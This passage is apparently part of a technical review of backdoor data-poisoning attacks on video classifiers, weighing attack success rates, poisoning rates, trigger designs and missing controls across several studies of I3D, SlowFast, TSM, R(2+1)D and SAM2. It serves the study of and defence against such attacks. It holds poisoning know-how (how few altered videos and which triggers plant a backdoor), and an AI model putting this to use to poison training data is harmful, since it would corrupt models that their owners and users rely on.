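The simplest improvement is to plot ASR against poisoning rate and find the rate at which ASR reaches 90%. For the two imaginary networks, these rates are 1.5% and 3%, which means an attacker would have to plant about 143 and 286 altered videos in the first UCF-101 training split. The precision of this estimate depends on which poisoning rates the experimenters try. Li and colleagues used 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. If a network's ASR passes 90% between 2% and 5%, the required number could be anything from 191 to 477 videos.

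This measure assumes that more poisoning always helps the attacker. In the clean-label attack by Zhao and colleagues, the ASR first rose as they altered a larger share of the target-class videos, then fell to nearly zero when they altered all of them. A single threshold can't describe this pattern, so comparisons of clean-label attacks need the ASR across the whole range of poisoning rates.

Experimenters can also hold the poisoning rate constant and weaken the trigger by shrinking a patch, making a pattern fainter or altering fewer frames. On I3D, Zhao and colleagues achieved an ASR of 61.2% with a patch 16 pixels wide and 93.7% with one 28 pixels wide. Li and colleagues add their trigger in a transformed domain, where they varied its magnitude from 50 to 500,000. A test based on the number of altered frames favours the attacker against networks that take short clips, because each altered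 frame is a larger share of the input.

Whether a network learns the trigger or the actions first is informative even if every network ends up near 100%. Li and colleagues recorded clean accuracy and ASR over the first five of ten epochs (passes through the training data). If the ASR levels off while clean accuracy is still climbing, the trigger was easier to learn than the actions. But this order depends heavily on the starting weights. With weights pretrained on Kinetics, clean accuracy will climb quickly and the backdoor may appear to lag behind. The same architecture trained from random weights could show the reverse.

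### The missing control

A high ASR shows that triggered videos end up in the target class. It does not show that poisoning is the reason. The trigger might push videos towards that class in a network that nobody has poisoned, and the way to find out is to add the trigger to the test videos and classify them with a clean model of the same architecture. If $\text{ASR}_0$ is the share that the clean model assigns to the target class, then

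$$\frac{\text{ASR} - \text{ASR}_0}{1 - \text{ASR}_0}$$

estimates how much of the remaining room for success the poisoning accounts for. If a clean model already assigned 40% of triggered videos to the target class, an ASR of 82% would shrink to 70% on this scale.

Hammoud et al. and Li et al. both trained clean models and reported their accuracy but not their ASR. This omission matters little for their high results, because a faint sine wave or a white square is unlikely to make a clean network label 97% of videos "Apply Eye Makeup". It matters more for low results. FTrojan's 3.52% with one altered frame is 133 of 3,783 videos, of which about 44 may be real makeup videos. Without the clean model's ASR, nobody can tell whether the other 90 or so reflect a weak backdoor or I3D's ordinary mistakes.

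The control matters most for the attack by Zhao and colleagues, because they optimised their trigger to make a clean model output the target class. A trigger that works on one clean network may well work on another trained on the same data. They report an ASR of 68.1% at a poisoning rate of "0.001%" of the entire dataset, but that would be less than one video. They probably mean a fraction of 0.001, or about ten videos. They appear to make the same mistake when they describe a patch 16 pixels wide as 0.005% of the frame, since it covers 0.5%. Success with ten videos could mean that I3D learns this trigger very easily, or that the trigger would work almost as well without poisoning. The near-zero ASR when they altered the whole target class suggests that the trigger doesn't fool every network trained on UCF-101. But that network had no unaltered makeup videos to learn from, so it is a poor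 substitute for a clean one.

The control takes little extra work. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), a study of image classifiers, trained a clean baseline for every combination of dataset and model and prepared a set of non-target test images with the trigger. Running those images through the baseline gives $\text{ASR}_0$ with no further training. *BadDreamer* (2026), which attacks models that predict how a driving scene will develop, includes a poisoning rate of 0% alongside 2.5% and 5%. It also tests whether objects similar to the trigger activate the backdoor. In the full driving system, the attack succeeded 86.2% of the time with the trigger, a delivery rider in a yellow helmet, compared with 24.6% for a rider in blue and 31.4% for a yellow bicycle. Such a test can distinguish a model that has learned a specific trigger from one that responds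 to anything roughly like it.

### How much a gap of 1.7 points means

When Hammoud and colleagues put the BadNet patch on UCF-101 videos, the ASR was 97.78% for TSM and 99.47% for SlowFast. With 3,739 non-target videos, the attack failed on about 83 videos for TSM and 20 for SlowFast. The fourfold difference in failures looks substantial, even though the difference in ASR is less than two percentage points and looks negligible.

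If every test video were an independent draw, the standard error of an ASR $p$ measured on $n$ videos would be

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error is 0.24 percentage points for TSM and 0.12 for SlowFast. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.24^2 + 0.12^2} \approx 0.27$ points, so the gap of 1.69 points has a 95% interval of roughly 1.2 to 2.2. By this calculation, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test videos.

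But the videos aren't independent. Soomro and colleagues note on the dataset's page that the videos in a group come from a single long video. A patch that is hard to detect against one gymnasium wall will be hard to detect in all the videos filmed there. The variance grows by a factor of about $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the average number of videos per group and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. UCF-101 has 13,320 videos in 2,525 groups, so $m$ is about 5.3. In the worst case, where all videos in a group succeed or fail together, the standard error of the difference rises to 0.62 points and the interval widens to between 0.5 and 2.9, which still excludes zero.

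Training is a more serious source of uncertainty. The interval describes how these two trained networks would do on other videos of the same kind. Retraining TSM and SlowFast with a different random order of videos, or a different random choice of videos to poison, could change the results in ways the interval does not cover. Hammoud and colleagues give one result for each combination of network and trigger, with no measure of spread. If an architecture's ASR typically varied by one point between runs, two single runs would often differ by 1.4 points by chance.

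Their clean accuracies suggest that variation of about this size is possible. On Kinetics-Sounds, a subset of Kinetics whose classes are recognisable by ear, the clean I3D scored 81.41%. Thirteen versions poisoned with different triggers, in some or all frames, scored between 81.67% and 82.97%. Poisoning is unlikely to have improved all thirteen, and a slightly unlucky clean run would explain the pattern. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* fixes the random seed, which makes results repeatable but doesn't show how much they would change with another seed. Measuring that would take several runs per architecture.

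### What changes along with the architecture

Even a difference in vulnerability between architectures that persists over many runs may have little to do with how the networks combine frames, because the three main studies differ in most other respects, and the networks within a study often do too.

| | Hammoud and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | I3D, SlowFast, TSM | SlowFast, R(2+1)D, S3D, I3D; also TimeSformer | I3D; ResNet-50 with LSTM |
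| Starting weights | Kinetics-400 for all | Weights from 8-frame videos for TimeSformer; not given for the others | Kinetics-400 for I3D; ImageNet for ResNet-50 |
| Frames | 32 for I3D | 32; 8 for TimeSformer | 64 for I3D; one frame in five for the LSTM |
| Optimiser and epochs on UCF-101 | SGD, 40 | AdamW, 10; SGD, 5 for TimeSformer | Not given |
| Frozen layers | None mentioned | None mentioned | All of ResNet-50 |
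| Clean accuracy on UCF-101 | I3D 93.95%, SlowFast 96.72%, TSM 94.77% | SlowFast 84.5%, R(2+1)D 77.4%, S3D 90.6%, I3D 89.0% | I3D 91.5%, LSTM network 76.6% |
| Main poisoning rate | 10% of the whole set | 20% of the whole set | 30% of the target class |

Hammoud and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison, since their three networks share the ResNet-50 backbone, the pretraining dataset and the optimiser. The two networks that Zhao and colleagues compared, I3D and a ResNet-50 combined with an LSTM, differ in nearly every respect. In the second network, they trained only the LSTM and froze ResNet-50 after pretraining on ImageNet, a collection of still images. Poisoned training could therefore adjust I3D's filters to the trigger, but not ResNet-50's. If the two networks differ in ASR, the frozen layers are as plausible a reason as the LSTM.

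The training procedure can strongly affect a model's accuracy. SlowFast's clean accuracy on UCF-101 is 96.72% in one study and 84.5% in another. The ranking of architectures also changes, with SlowFast more accurate than I3D in Hammoud and colleagues' study but less accurate in Li and colleagues'. The two groups used different optimisers, learning rates and numbers of epochs, and probably different starting weights, so an ASR reported for SlowFast applies to SlowFast as trained in that study.

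Clean accuracy may affect how easily a network learns a backdoor. When a network has poor features for recognising actions, the trigger is relatively more useful for reducing the training loss. Li and colleagues consider R(2+1)D the most susceptible of their 3D networks, and it also had the lowest clean accuracy, 77.4%. Its factorised convolutions could explain its susceptibility, but so could ten epochs of training that suited it badly.

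A common protocol makes architectures easier to compare but does not remove every difficulty. Plinskiy and colleagues built VCR-Bench because differences in frame sampling, cropping and averaging can influence reported robustness as much as the model does. They tested the classifiers with the same attacks and concluded that how a network combines information over time matters more than whether it is convolutional or a transformer. R(2+1)D had the highest average attack success rate (ASR), 76.92%, while TSM had 54.91%. However, R(2+1)D also had lower clean accuracy (46.96%, compared with 63.09% for TSM), and the main experiments used only 100 Kinetics videos. TSN, which simply averages frames, had an ASR of 58.41%, close to TSM's, so TSM's mixing of neighbouring frames seems to have made little difference. These are test-time attacks on clean models, so the ranking may not hold for backdoors.

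The poisoning rates are further apart than the percentages suggest. In the first UCF-101 split, 10% of the whole training set is about 954 videos and 20% is about 1,907. Zhao and colleagues altered only 30. (Li and colleagues describe adding poisoned videos to the clean set. If the originals stay in, their 20% is closer to 17% of the enlarged set.)

Changing labels also changes what the target class contains. After an attacker relabels 954 videos from other classes as "Apply Eye Makeup", about 90% of the videos with that label show some other action and contain the trigger. With 1,907 relabelled videos, the share is about 95%. In the clean-label attack, all 101 videos with the label still show makeup, and 71 of them have no trigger. If an I3D had an ASR above 99% under the label-changing attack and an LSTM network had a lower ASR under the clean-label attack, the difference would therefore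 be almost no evidence of how 3D convolution affects vulnerability.

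## Temporal shift against 3D convolution: the direct comparison

Hammoud and colleagues attacked TSM, I3D and SlowFast using the same triggers, poisoning rate and pretraining dataset. If temporal shift gives a classifier protection that 3D convolution does not, it should appear in this comparison. They released the study in 2023, and the workshop version followed in June 2024.

All three networks had a ResNet-50 backbone and started from Kinetics-400 weights. The attack altered and relabelled 10% of the whole UCF-101 training set. According to the supplement by Hammoud and colleagues, training ran for 40 epochs, with 64 videos per batch and a learning rate of 0.002. All other settings were the defaults in MMAction2, an open-source library of video models.

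The weak point of this set-up is the number of frames per clip. I3D received 32, but Hammoud and colleagues don't report the number for TSM or SlowFast. Lin and colleagues, who designed TSM, used 8 or 16. If TSM also received 8 in this comparison, the networks differed in the number of frames they received as well as in how they combine them.

### Six triggers on three networks

Three of the six triggers come from image research and were applied to every frame: BadNet's patch, SIG's stripes and FTrojan's frequency changes. The other three imitate faults that occur in ordinary video, so a viewer who notices one has little reason to suspect an attack. Frame lag makes the video stutter, video corruption imitates a compression glitch, and motion blur smears the picture. On UCF-101, Hammoud and colleagues altered only two frames for the lag and five for the glitch and the blur.

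| Trigger | Frames altered | I3D | SlowFast | TSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | all | 99.63% | 99.47% | 97.78% |
| SIG | all | 99.97% | 99.97% | 99.47% |
| FTrojan | all | 99.34% | 98.52% | 100.00% |
| Frame lag | 2 | 97.20% | 99.97% | 97.96% |
| Video corruption | 5 | 99.87% | 99.76% | 98.97% |
| Motion blur | 5 | 99.92% | 99.55% | 99.39% |

Every ASR was between 97.20% and 100%. Each network learned each trigger, so temporal shift gave no useful protection at this poisoning rate. Clean accuracy barely changed. The largest drop was about one percentage point, for I3D with frame lag, and several poisoned networks were slightly more accurate than the clean ones. Checking clean accuracy alone would therefore not have revealed a backdoor in any of the 18 models.

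TSM has the lowest ASR on four of the six triggers, but this is weak evidence that it is harder to attack. If the three networks were equally vulnerable and their order on each trigger were random, one of them would have the lowest ASR on at least four triggers about 30% of the time. The average ASRs are also very close, at 98.9% for TSM, 99.3% for I3D and 99.5% for SlowFast. Excluding the BadNet trigger reduces the gap between TSM and I3D from 0.39 to 0.10 percentage points.

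FTrojan reverses the order. TSM classified every triggered video as the target class, while SlowFast did so for all but 56. This difference may be due to chance, since each network was trained only once. TSM's first layer doesn't seem to explain it. That layer processes each frame separately, so it can't blur a faint pattern by averaging it with neighbouring frames. But the first layer of SlowFast's Slow pathway also processes frames separately, and SlowFast had the lowest ASR on this trigger.

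On FTrojan and frame lag, I3D's ASR is closer to TSM's than to SlowFast's, even though I3D and SlowFast both use 3D convolution. If the type of convolution determined vulnerability, the two 3D networks should resemble each other more than either resembles TSM. The largest gap between I3D and any other network in the table, 2.77 points on frame lag, is with another 3D network.

The test procedure could also account for small gaps. Hammoud and colleagues used the library's default testing protocols, and video models often differ in how many clips and crops they average. Feichtenhofer and colleagues averaged 30 views of each video for SlowFast, whereas Lin and colleagues sometimes tested TSM on a single view. One bad crop can make the attack fail on a single view but would hardly change an average over 30. This difference could produce a gap of a point or two on BadNet even between identical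 networks.

It is also unclear whether the image triggers in this comparison were identical in every frame or varied between frames. The I3D column above shows the results for identical triggers. With varying triggers, I3D's ASR is 99.97% for BadNet, 100% for SIG and 99.34% for FTrojan, and TSM's rank does not change for any of the three attacks.

At this near-ceiling poisoning rate, the comparison is good evidence that TSM is not immune to backdoors, but very weak evidence about whether it needs more poisoned videos than I3D to learn one. Testing that would require training the same three networks with perhaps 0.1% to 2% of the whole training set poisoned, with several runs each.

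### Does a 2D network miss a temporal trigger?

Most of these triggers can't be used to test whether a 2D network misses changes over time, because they are detectable in single frames. Motion blur removes sharp edges from each frame it affects, and a spatial filter can detect that. A compression glitch is also detectable in a single frame. Frame lag is the only one of the six that might not be.

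Suppose the lag freezes the video by replacing the two frames after $x_t$ with copies of $x_t$. Every frame in the altered clip still comes from the original video, but a filter that subtracts each frame from the next gives exactly zero across the whole picture twice in a row. This rarely happens in natural video, because even a slight camera movement changes many pixels, so a network that compares frames can easily recognise the freeze.

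TSM learned the trigger, with an ASR of 97.96%. The attack failed on 77 of 3,783 test videos, compared with 106 for I3D and one for SlowFast. If the lag really leaves no trace in single frames, then TSM can learn such a trigger despite using 2D convolutions. This is not very surprising, because TSM is equivalent to a sparse 3D convolution.

This condition matters because Hammoud and colleagues describe the trigger only as a "two-frame lag" in the video. If their software blended neighbouring frames to produce the lag, each altered frame would contain a faint double image. TSM could then have learned to detect the double image with its spatial filters, and its temporal shifts might have contributed nothing.

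A 2D network that only averages frame scores would settle the question, but the study did not include one. TSN, the design that Lin and colleagues took as their starting point, would suit the purpose well. It can use the same ResNet-50, the same Kinetics pretraining and the same frames as TSM, so that the shifts are the only difference. If TSN samples $K$ frames and computes scores $f(x)$ for each, a freeze changes its average score by

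$$\frac{1}{K}\bigl[\,2f(x_t) - f(x_{t+1}) - f(x_{t+2})\,\bigr].$$

This change is small because neighbouring frames look much alike. Its direction also varies from video to video, so TSN has nothing consistent to associate with the target class. If TSN's ASR stayed near the 1% expected without a backdoor, TSM would have to be learning the lag through its shifts. If TSN's ASR reached 95%, the trigger would have to be visible in single frames, and TSM's success would not show whether it uses temporal information.

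Researchers could also switch off the shifts in the poisoned TSM without retraining it. But the later layers were trained on shifted channels, so clean accuracy would fall too, and it would be hard to tell whether a drop in attack success came from losing the backdoor or from damage to the network.

The gap between SlowFast and I3D on this trigger is harder to dismiss than the others. Even if test videos from the same source all succeed or fail together, the 95% interval for the difference is about 1.6 to 4.0 percentage points. A plausible explanation is that SlowFast's Fast pathway compares frames from its first layer onwards, where identical frames are still easy to detect. Xie and colleagues found that the lowest layers of an I3D trained on Kinetics had become almost two-dimensional, so by the time such a network compares frames, it may have discarded the details that make a freeze obvious.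 However, they studied I3D with a different backbone, and a second training run could narrow the gap.

The attack's 97.20% ASR against I3D is also less weak than its rank in the table suggests. The lag altered only two of I3D's 32 input frames, and even BadNet and SIG had ASRs below 96% when only one frame contained the trigger. On HMDB-51 and Kinetics-Sounds, where the lag altered three frames, the ASR against I3D was 98.76% and 98.19%. If TSM took only 8 frames per clip, the two altered frames made up a quarter of its input but a sixteenth of I3D's, which could easily explain TSM's slightly higher ASR.

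### Cleaner temporal triggers from 2026

Two studies from 2026 use triggers that would make a stricter test than frame lag, but both apply them to spiking neural networks, whose units communicate through discrete pulses. These networks often process recordings from event cameras, which register brightness changes at each pixel.

*T-Backdoor* (2026) describes three triggers that consist only of rearranged time steps. One changes the playback speed, one delays the whole recording by a fixed number of steps, and one swaps the same pairs of frames in every poisoned recording. The swap is especially useful for comparing architectures because a swap within the sampled clip leaves the average of the frame scores unchanged, whereas a freeze changes it slightly by duplicating some frames and dropping others. TSN therefore could not learn the swap backdoor at any poisoning rate. If TSM and I3D learned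 it, any difference between them would come from how they use frame order, since there would be no spatial trace for either to use.

*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) moves events in time without adding or removing any, so the trigger disappears when all the time steps are summed into one picture. It leaves labels unchanged. The study tests the triggers on a clean model as well as on poisoned ones, a control missing from the video experiments, and repeats the runs with three random seeds. On N-MNIST, an event-camera version of a dataset of handwritten digits, a clean convolutional model assigned about 1.2% of time-shifted recordings to the target class. After poisoning, the ASR for this trigger was 22%, while other triggers reached 100% in some configurations.

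The time shift was consistently the weakest trigger. It moves all events in time and wraps those pushed past the end back to the beginning, so most events that were close together stay close together. Triggers that packed events into a shorter period worked better. *Temporal Poisoning* concludes that learning depends on a repeatable change in how events are distributed and coincide, and that an arbitrary change to their timing is not enough. A test on video classifiers could have the same problem, because a network that can register the order of frames may still fail to learn a trigger that changes the order only slightly.

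Neither study tests TSM, I3D or SlowFast, so they don't change the 2023 result for those networks. Spiking networks update their units step by step and work on much simpler recordings, so these success rates don't carry over to RGB video.

### Triggers that vary from frame to frame

Hammoud and colleagues also compared identical and varying versions of five image triggers, but only on I3D. Varying the trigger increased the ASR in 11 of 15 combinations of trigger and dataset, reduced it in three and left it unchanged in one. On UCF-101 the change was at most 0.34 percentage points, since every trigger already had an ASR above 99%.

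The largest increase was for Blend on HMDB-51, from 86.73% to 95.95%. The identical version of Blend mixes in a trigger image, while the varying version mixes in fresh uniform noise for each frame. The increase may come from I3D's temporal filters, which could detect that the pattern changes between frames, but noise may also be easier to detect than that image, even in a single frame. On Kinetics-Sounds, varying the trigger reduced Blend's ASR from 97.54% to 95.79%.

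Hammoud and colleagues write that varying the trigger "almost always" improves clean accuracy as well as ASR. Their results support only the claim about ASR. Clean accuracy rose in five of the 15 combinations, fell in eight and stayed the same in two, and most of the changes could be due to chance.

Triggers that change from frame to frame are a poor test of whether 3D convolution makes a network more vulnerable. A patch that changes position between frames is still complete in each one, so a network that averages frame scores could learn it without comparing frames. To isolate the effect of time, an experimenter would have to keep the same set of frame patterns and change only their order.

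### How many frames need the trigger

In the direct comparison, the number of altered frames needed for an attack differed far more between triggers than between networks. With I3D on UCF-101, the identical version of FTrojan needed 16 of the 32 frames, while BadNet worked with one. Kinetics-Sounds was harder to attack. In the table below, the first figure in each pair is for an identical trigger and the second for a varying one. The number of altered frames was the same in training and testing.

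| Trigger on Kinetics-Sounds (I3D) | 1 frame | 8 frames | 16 frames | All 32 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 83.03 / 78.89% | 98.64 / 98.25% | 99.16 / 99.61% | 99.09 / 99.74% |
| Blend | 49.09 / 4.66% | 91.97 / 88.66% | 96.63 / 95.98% | 97.54 / 95.79% |
| SIG | 88.93 / 69.17% | 96.44 / 98.96% | 98.70 / 99.74% | 99.87 / 100.00% |
| WaNet | 17.81 / 5.05% | 90.16 / 73.31% | 92.42 / 91.97% | 99.09 / 99.61% |
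| FTrojan | 5.25 / 6.41% | 5.76 / 5.76% | 5.95 / 60.49% | 97.86 / 95.27% |

With one altered frame, the same WaNet trigger on the same network has an attack success rate of 17.81% here and 69.84% on UCF-101. Only the dataset and a few training settings differ. This 52-point gap is nearly twenty times the largest gap between architectures in the direct comparison, so a ranking of networks from UCF-101 alone may not hold on another dataset.

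In the first column, where only one frame is altered, the two versions of Blend differ by 44 points even though the trigger cannot vary within the clip. The difference must come from something else, such as the different patterns, the choice of a new pattern for each video, or chance in training. On UCF-101, the varying version did slightly better with one frame, at 71.11% compared with 65.15%.

FTrojan's results look almost all-or-nothing. With eight altered frames on UCF-101, the identical version has an ASR of 3.75%, while the varying version reaches 96.33%. Near the threshold between failure and success, small differences could decide whether a network learns the backdoor. Comparing TSM and I3D there with a single run each might show a 90-point gap that disappears or reverses when the runs are repeated.

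In a separate experiment on UCF-101, Hammoud and colleagues varied the number of altered frames in I3D's training and test clips independently. The network trained on a single altered frame per poisoned clip generally had the highest ASR, whether the test clips contained 1, 8, 16 or 32 altered frames. They conclude that ASR rises mainly when more frames are altered in the test clips, and that the number altered in the training clips matters much less.

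This makes sense if the final layer pools evidence from the whole clip. A network trained with the trigger in all 32 frames can learn only a weak response to each one, because the responses add up. If a test clip then has only one altered frame, that weak response is too small to change the prediction when pooled with 31 ordinary frames. Training on a single altered frame forces the network to develop a response strong enough to decide the class alone. The result probably doesn't extend to FTrojan, which I3D failed to learn from one frame.

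Hammoud and colleagues did not repeat any of these tests on TSM or SlowFast. Doing so would have been more informative than the direct comparison, where scores were nearly perfect, because I3D's results with one altered frame are far enough below 100% for another network to score noticeably higher. All the networks would need clips of equal length, so that one altered frame is the same share of each network's input.

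### A larger effect in video segmentation

Architecture may matter more when a model does something other than choose one label for a clip. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*, first released in December 2025, attacked SAM2, a model that outlines whichever object a user indicates with a point, a box or a mask. The attack was meant to make SAM2 return an empty outline whenever a frame contained the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 5%, four standard image triggers, including BadNet and WaNet, had success rates of at most 4.0% with a point prompt, and a clean model already returned empty outlines for up to 2.1% of frames. With a box or a mask, every standard attack scored 0%. The paper's explanation is that the prompt keeps the model's attention on the indicated object, and that clean and triggered frames push the image encoder's weights in similar directions,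 so the encoder never learns to represent the trigger separately. SAM2 can register these triggers, since a training procedure designed to separate triggered frames from clean ones raised the Blend trigger's success rate from 3.4% to 95.3% with a point prompt. The comparison with action classifiers is loose because the task, the training objective and the definition of success all differ, and SAM2 trained for only five epochs at a low learning rate. Still, the failure of triggers that exceed 97% success on I3D suggests that a second input indicating the relevant object can hinder a backdoor far more than the choice between temporal shift and 3D convolution does.

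## Triggers spread over time: four 3D networks and a transformer

The comparison of TSM, I3D and SlowFast used one poisoning rate, at which every attack nearly always succeeded. Li and colleagues also tested much lower rates, down to 1% of the whole training set, and found that the networks differ sharply at those rates. They attacked SlowFast, R(2+1)D, S3D and I3D, and ran a smaller test on the transformer TimeSformer. They released the study in 2023 and published it in March 2024. They define their trigger over the whole clip and argue that a network has to combine consecutive frames to recognise it.

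### A trigger made of waves

A Fourier transform rewrites a clip as a sum of waves. Each wave has one frequency in time and two in space (vertical and horizontal), and a coefficient sets its strength. Li and colleagues add the same amount $\delta$ to a chosen set $I$ of coefficients and then turn the result back into a video. Because the transform is linear, this is the same as adding one fixed signal to every clip:

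$$\tilde{v} = \Pi\Bigl(v + \delta \sum_{k \in I} b_k\Bigr).$$

Here $v$ is the original clip, $b_k$ is the wave with frequencies $k$, and $\Pi$ turns the sum into valid pixel values. The change to most pixels is too small for a person to notice.

The set $I$ combines ten neighbouring time frequencies with 25 random vertical and 25 random horizontal ones, in every possible combination. Each wave is a product of one part that depends on the frame number $t$ and another that depends on the position $(y,x)$ in the picture, so the sum splits the same way:

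$$\sum_{k \in I} b_k = A(t)\,P(y,x).$$

$P$ is a texture, and $A(t)$ is a complex number. The size of $A(t)$ sets how strongly the texture appears in frame $t$, and its angle shifts the waves that make up the texture. Every frame in which $A(t)$ is not close to zero therefore contains a version of the same texture, so several frames are needed only to detect how the texture changes over time.

This makes the trigger a weaker test of temporal processing than it seems. Li and colleagues write that only a combination of subtle patterns in consecutive frames can activate the backdoor, but they did not try the trigger on single frames, on shuffled frames or on a network that averages frame scores. Spatial filters might well detect the texture without comparing frames.

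The trigger is also less evenly spread over time than its name suggests. Its ten neighbouring frequencies reinforce one another at the start of a clip and mostly cancel in the middle. With a standard Fourier transform of 32 frames, about 90% of the added energy falls in the first three and last two frames.

### Which time frequencies the trigger uses

The published paper gives the time indices as 35 to 44, but a 32-frame clip has only indices 0 to 31. The earlier version has the same numbers, and neither version explains them. In another experiment, the ten indices start at 90, which would require at least 100 positions on the time axis.

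Two possible explanations both conflict with other details in the paper. The axes may be in a different order, so that 35 to 44 are spatial frequencies, but then one of the other two sets would lie on the time axis, which is too short for the sets of up to 85 indices that Li and colleagues use. Or the software may have wrapped the indices around, so that 35 to 44 became 3 to 12 cycles per clip. Indices 60 to 69 would then be among the slowest changes, whereas Li and colleagues treat them as high frequencies that are harder to learn. The printed formula also lacks the factor of $2\pi$ in the standard transform.

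It is therefore unclear whether the trigger flickers quickly or slowly, so these results cannot settle, for instance, whether early temporal filters help with fast triggers. They can still show which networks learned this particular signal most easily.

### Success at a poisoning rate of 20%

In the main experiments, the attacker altered and relabelled 20% of the whole training set. Li and colleagues used UCF-101, HMDB-51 and 50 of the 310 signs in the Greek Sign Language dataset (GSL). The table gives the ASR, then the poisoned model's clean accuracy, with a clean model's accuracy in brackets.

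| Network | UCF-101 | HMDB-51 | GSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowFast | 97.9%; 81.0% (84.5%) | 97.6%; 59.8% (60.6%) | 99.9%; 89.6% (95.3%) |
| R(2+1)D | 99.4%; 69.9% (77.4%) | 99.6%; 53.0% (53.6%) | 100.0%; 91.1% (95.6%) |
| S3D | 96.9%; 90.3% (90.6%) | 90.4%; 67.5% (69.3%) | 100.0%; 93.8% (95.4%) |
| I3D | 97.3%; 87.5% (89.0%) | 85.0%; 59.0% (66.6%) | 99.5%; 92.2% (94.2%) |
| TimeSformer | 97.8%; 93.2% (not given) | not tested | not tested |

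The attack works on every network. On UCF-101 and GSL, the ASRs are too close to 100% to be of much use for comparing architectures. They vary more on HMDB-51, where I3D's ASR is almost 15 points below R(2+1)D's.

That gap disappears with a different trigger. Li and colleagues repeated the attack with a discrete cosine transform and with a wavelet transform, which represents a clip with small local patterns instead of waves that span it. On HMDB-51, I3D's ASR rose from 85.0% to 96.8% with the cosine version and 99.4% with the wavelet version. With the Fourier trigger, R(2+1)D has the highest ASR or ties for it on all three datasets, but it has the lowest ASR of the four 3D networks with the cosine trigger on HMDB-51 (96.5%) and the wavelet trigger on UCF-101 (99.0%).

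The wavelet trigger may not be meaningfully spread over time. Under the appendix's definition, adding the same amount to all the selected coefficients brightens a complete, regular grid of single pixels in each of five frames and leaves the other 27 unchanged. If the software followed that definition, this is a frame-wise trigger, and its ASR of at least 97.3% on every 3D network is unsurprising for a plainly visible spatial pattern.

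Poisoning also reduced clean accuracy more than in the TSM comparison. The drop averaged 3.1 percentage points over the 12 combinations of 3D network and dataset, but R(2+1)D lost 7.5 points on UCF-101 and I3D lost 7.6 on HMDB-51. An owner who knew what accuracy to expect might notice a loss of that size.

Under the same training procedure, SlowFast learned the Fourier trigger about as well as ordinary image triggers. On UCF-101, Li and colleagues report ASRs of 98.6% for BadNet, 99.4% for Blend, 99.9% for SIG, 95.3% for WaNet and 83.4% for FTrojan. Hammoud and colleagues achieved 98.52% with FTrojan on SlowFast while poisoning half as many videos. The two groups used different trigger settings and training procedures, which affected FTrojan's ASR more than the choice among the four 3D networks affected ASR on UCF-101.

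### What separates the networks

The networks differ much more at lower poisoning rates. With 1% of the whole UCF-101 training set poisoned (about 95 videos), R(2+1)D reached an ASR of around 80%, while the other three barely learned the backdoor. At 5% (about 477 videos), both R(2+1)D and SlowFast exceeded 90%.

Li and colleagues also varied how many spatial components they altered at each time frequency, at a poisoning rate of 5%. R(2+1)D and SlowFast reached an ASR of around 80% with 625 altered components, or 1.2% of the spatial spectrum. S3D learned the backdoor only when 7,225 components were altered, about twelve times as many.

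Both experiments include a test with 5% poisoning and 625 components per time frequency, using the same time indices and strength, but the ASR for R(2+1)D and SlowFast is above 90% in one and about 80% in the other. A different random choice of components or a different training run could explain this. Since results from nominally identical set-ups can differ by ten points or more, small gaps between networks in these tests mean little. The gap at 1% poisoning, where R(2+1)D is at 80% and the others have hardly begun to learn, is too large to dismiss on these grounds alone. But the ASR climbs steeply in that part of the curve, so repeated runs would be valuable there.

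The choice of time frequencies also matters. When Li and colleagues trained with higher indices, the attack became less effective on SlowFast, S3D and I3D but remained effective on R(2+1)D. They explain the decline by saying that low frequencies carry a video's large shapes and general brightness, so changing them produces more noticeable features. Given the confusion over the indices, the ranking of the networks is more reliable than this explanation.

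R(2+1)D also learned in an unusual order, picking up the backdoor in the first few passes through the training data, before it had learned to classify the actions. Li and colleagues take this as further evidence that the network is especially susceptible.

### Triggers that don't match the trained one

A backdoor can respond to signals the attacker never used in training, which Li and colleagues call "collateral damage". They trained each network with the trigger at time indices 35 to 44, then moved it to other sets of ten indices at test time without changing its spatial components.

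Lower indices activated the backdoor in all four networks, but activation became less frequent as the indices increased. SlowFast's ASR dropped quickly once the indices passed 50, whereas R(2+1)D's stayed high. Test indices starting at 45 or above don't overlap with the trained ones, so even SlowFast responded to some triggers that shared no temporal frequency with the original.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the conversion back to valid pixel values. Clipping a pixel that has become too bright or too dark slightly changes every coefficient, including those the attacker did not modify, and the network may learn to associate these side effects with the target class.

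The structure of the trigger suggests a simpler explanation. Moving the time indices changes only the angle of $A(t)$, not its size, and leaves the texture $P$ unchanged, so the texture appears in the same frames at the same strength. In the first frame, where $t=0$, all ten waves equal 1 whatever their frequency, so the matched and mismatched triggers are identical there. With a 32-frame transform, that frame alone contains 31% of the added energy. A network that had learned to detect the texture in the first frame would respond to every version.

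On this account, R(2+1)D relied mostly on the texture, and SlowFast relied more on how it changed over time. That would fit SlowFast's design, since its Fast pathway compares frames starting in its first layer. An experimenter could test this by keeping the time indices and changing the spatial components instead. Some of the response should survive if clipping is responsible, but most of it should disappear if the networks learned the texture.

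Li and colleagues take this result as a sign that SlowFast is relatively robust and R(2+1)D vulnerable, but the test measures how precisely a network recognises a trigger, not how easily an attacker can plant one. SlowFast is the most selective of the four networks in this test, yet at 5% poisoning it learned the backdoor almost as readily as R(2+1)D. If a network responds to many variants of the trigger, its backdoor might even be easier to detect, because a defender would be more likely to find a signal that activates it.

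R(2+1)D's broad response is harder to interpret because the experiment lacked a control. Relabelling 20% of the training set made the target class by far the largest, so an inaccurate network might predict it whenever a video looks unusual, and R(2+1)D had the lowest clean accuracy of the four networks. Adding an unrelated distortion as strong as the trigger to the test videos would show how often this happens.

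### Is R(2+1)D inherently more susceptible?

Li and colleagues believe so, and R(2+1)D was the easiest to attack in nearly every test that found a difference between the networks. But these tests are not independent, because they all use the Fourier trigger on UCF-101, and in all of them R(2+1)D had not learned the dataset very well.

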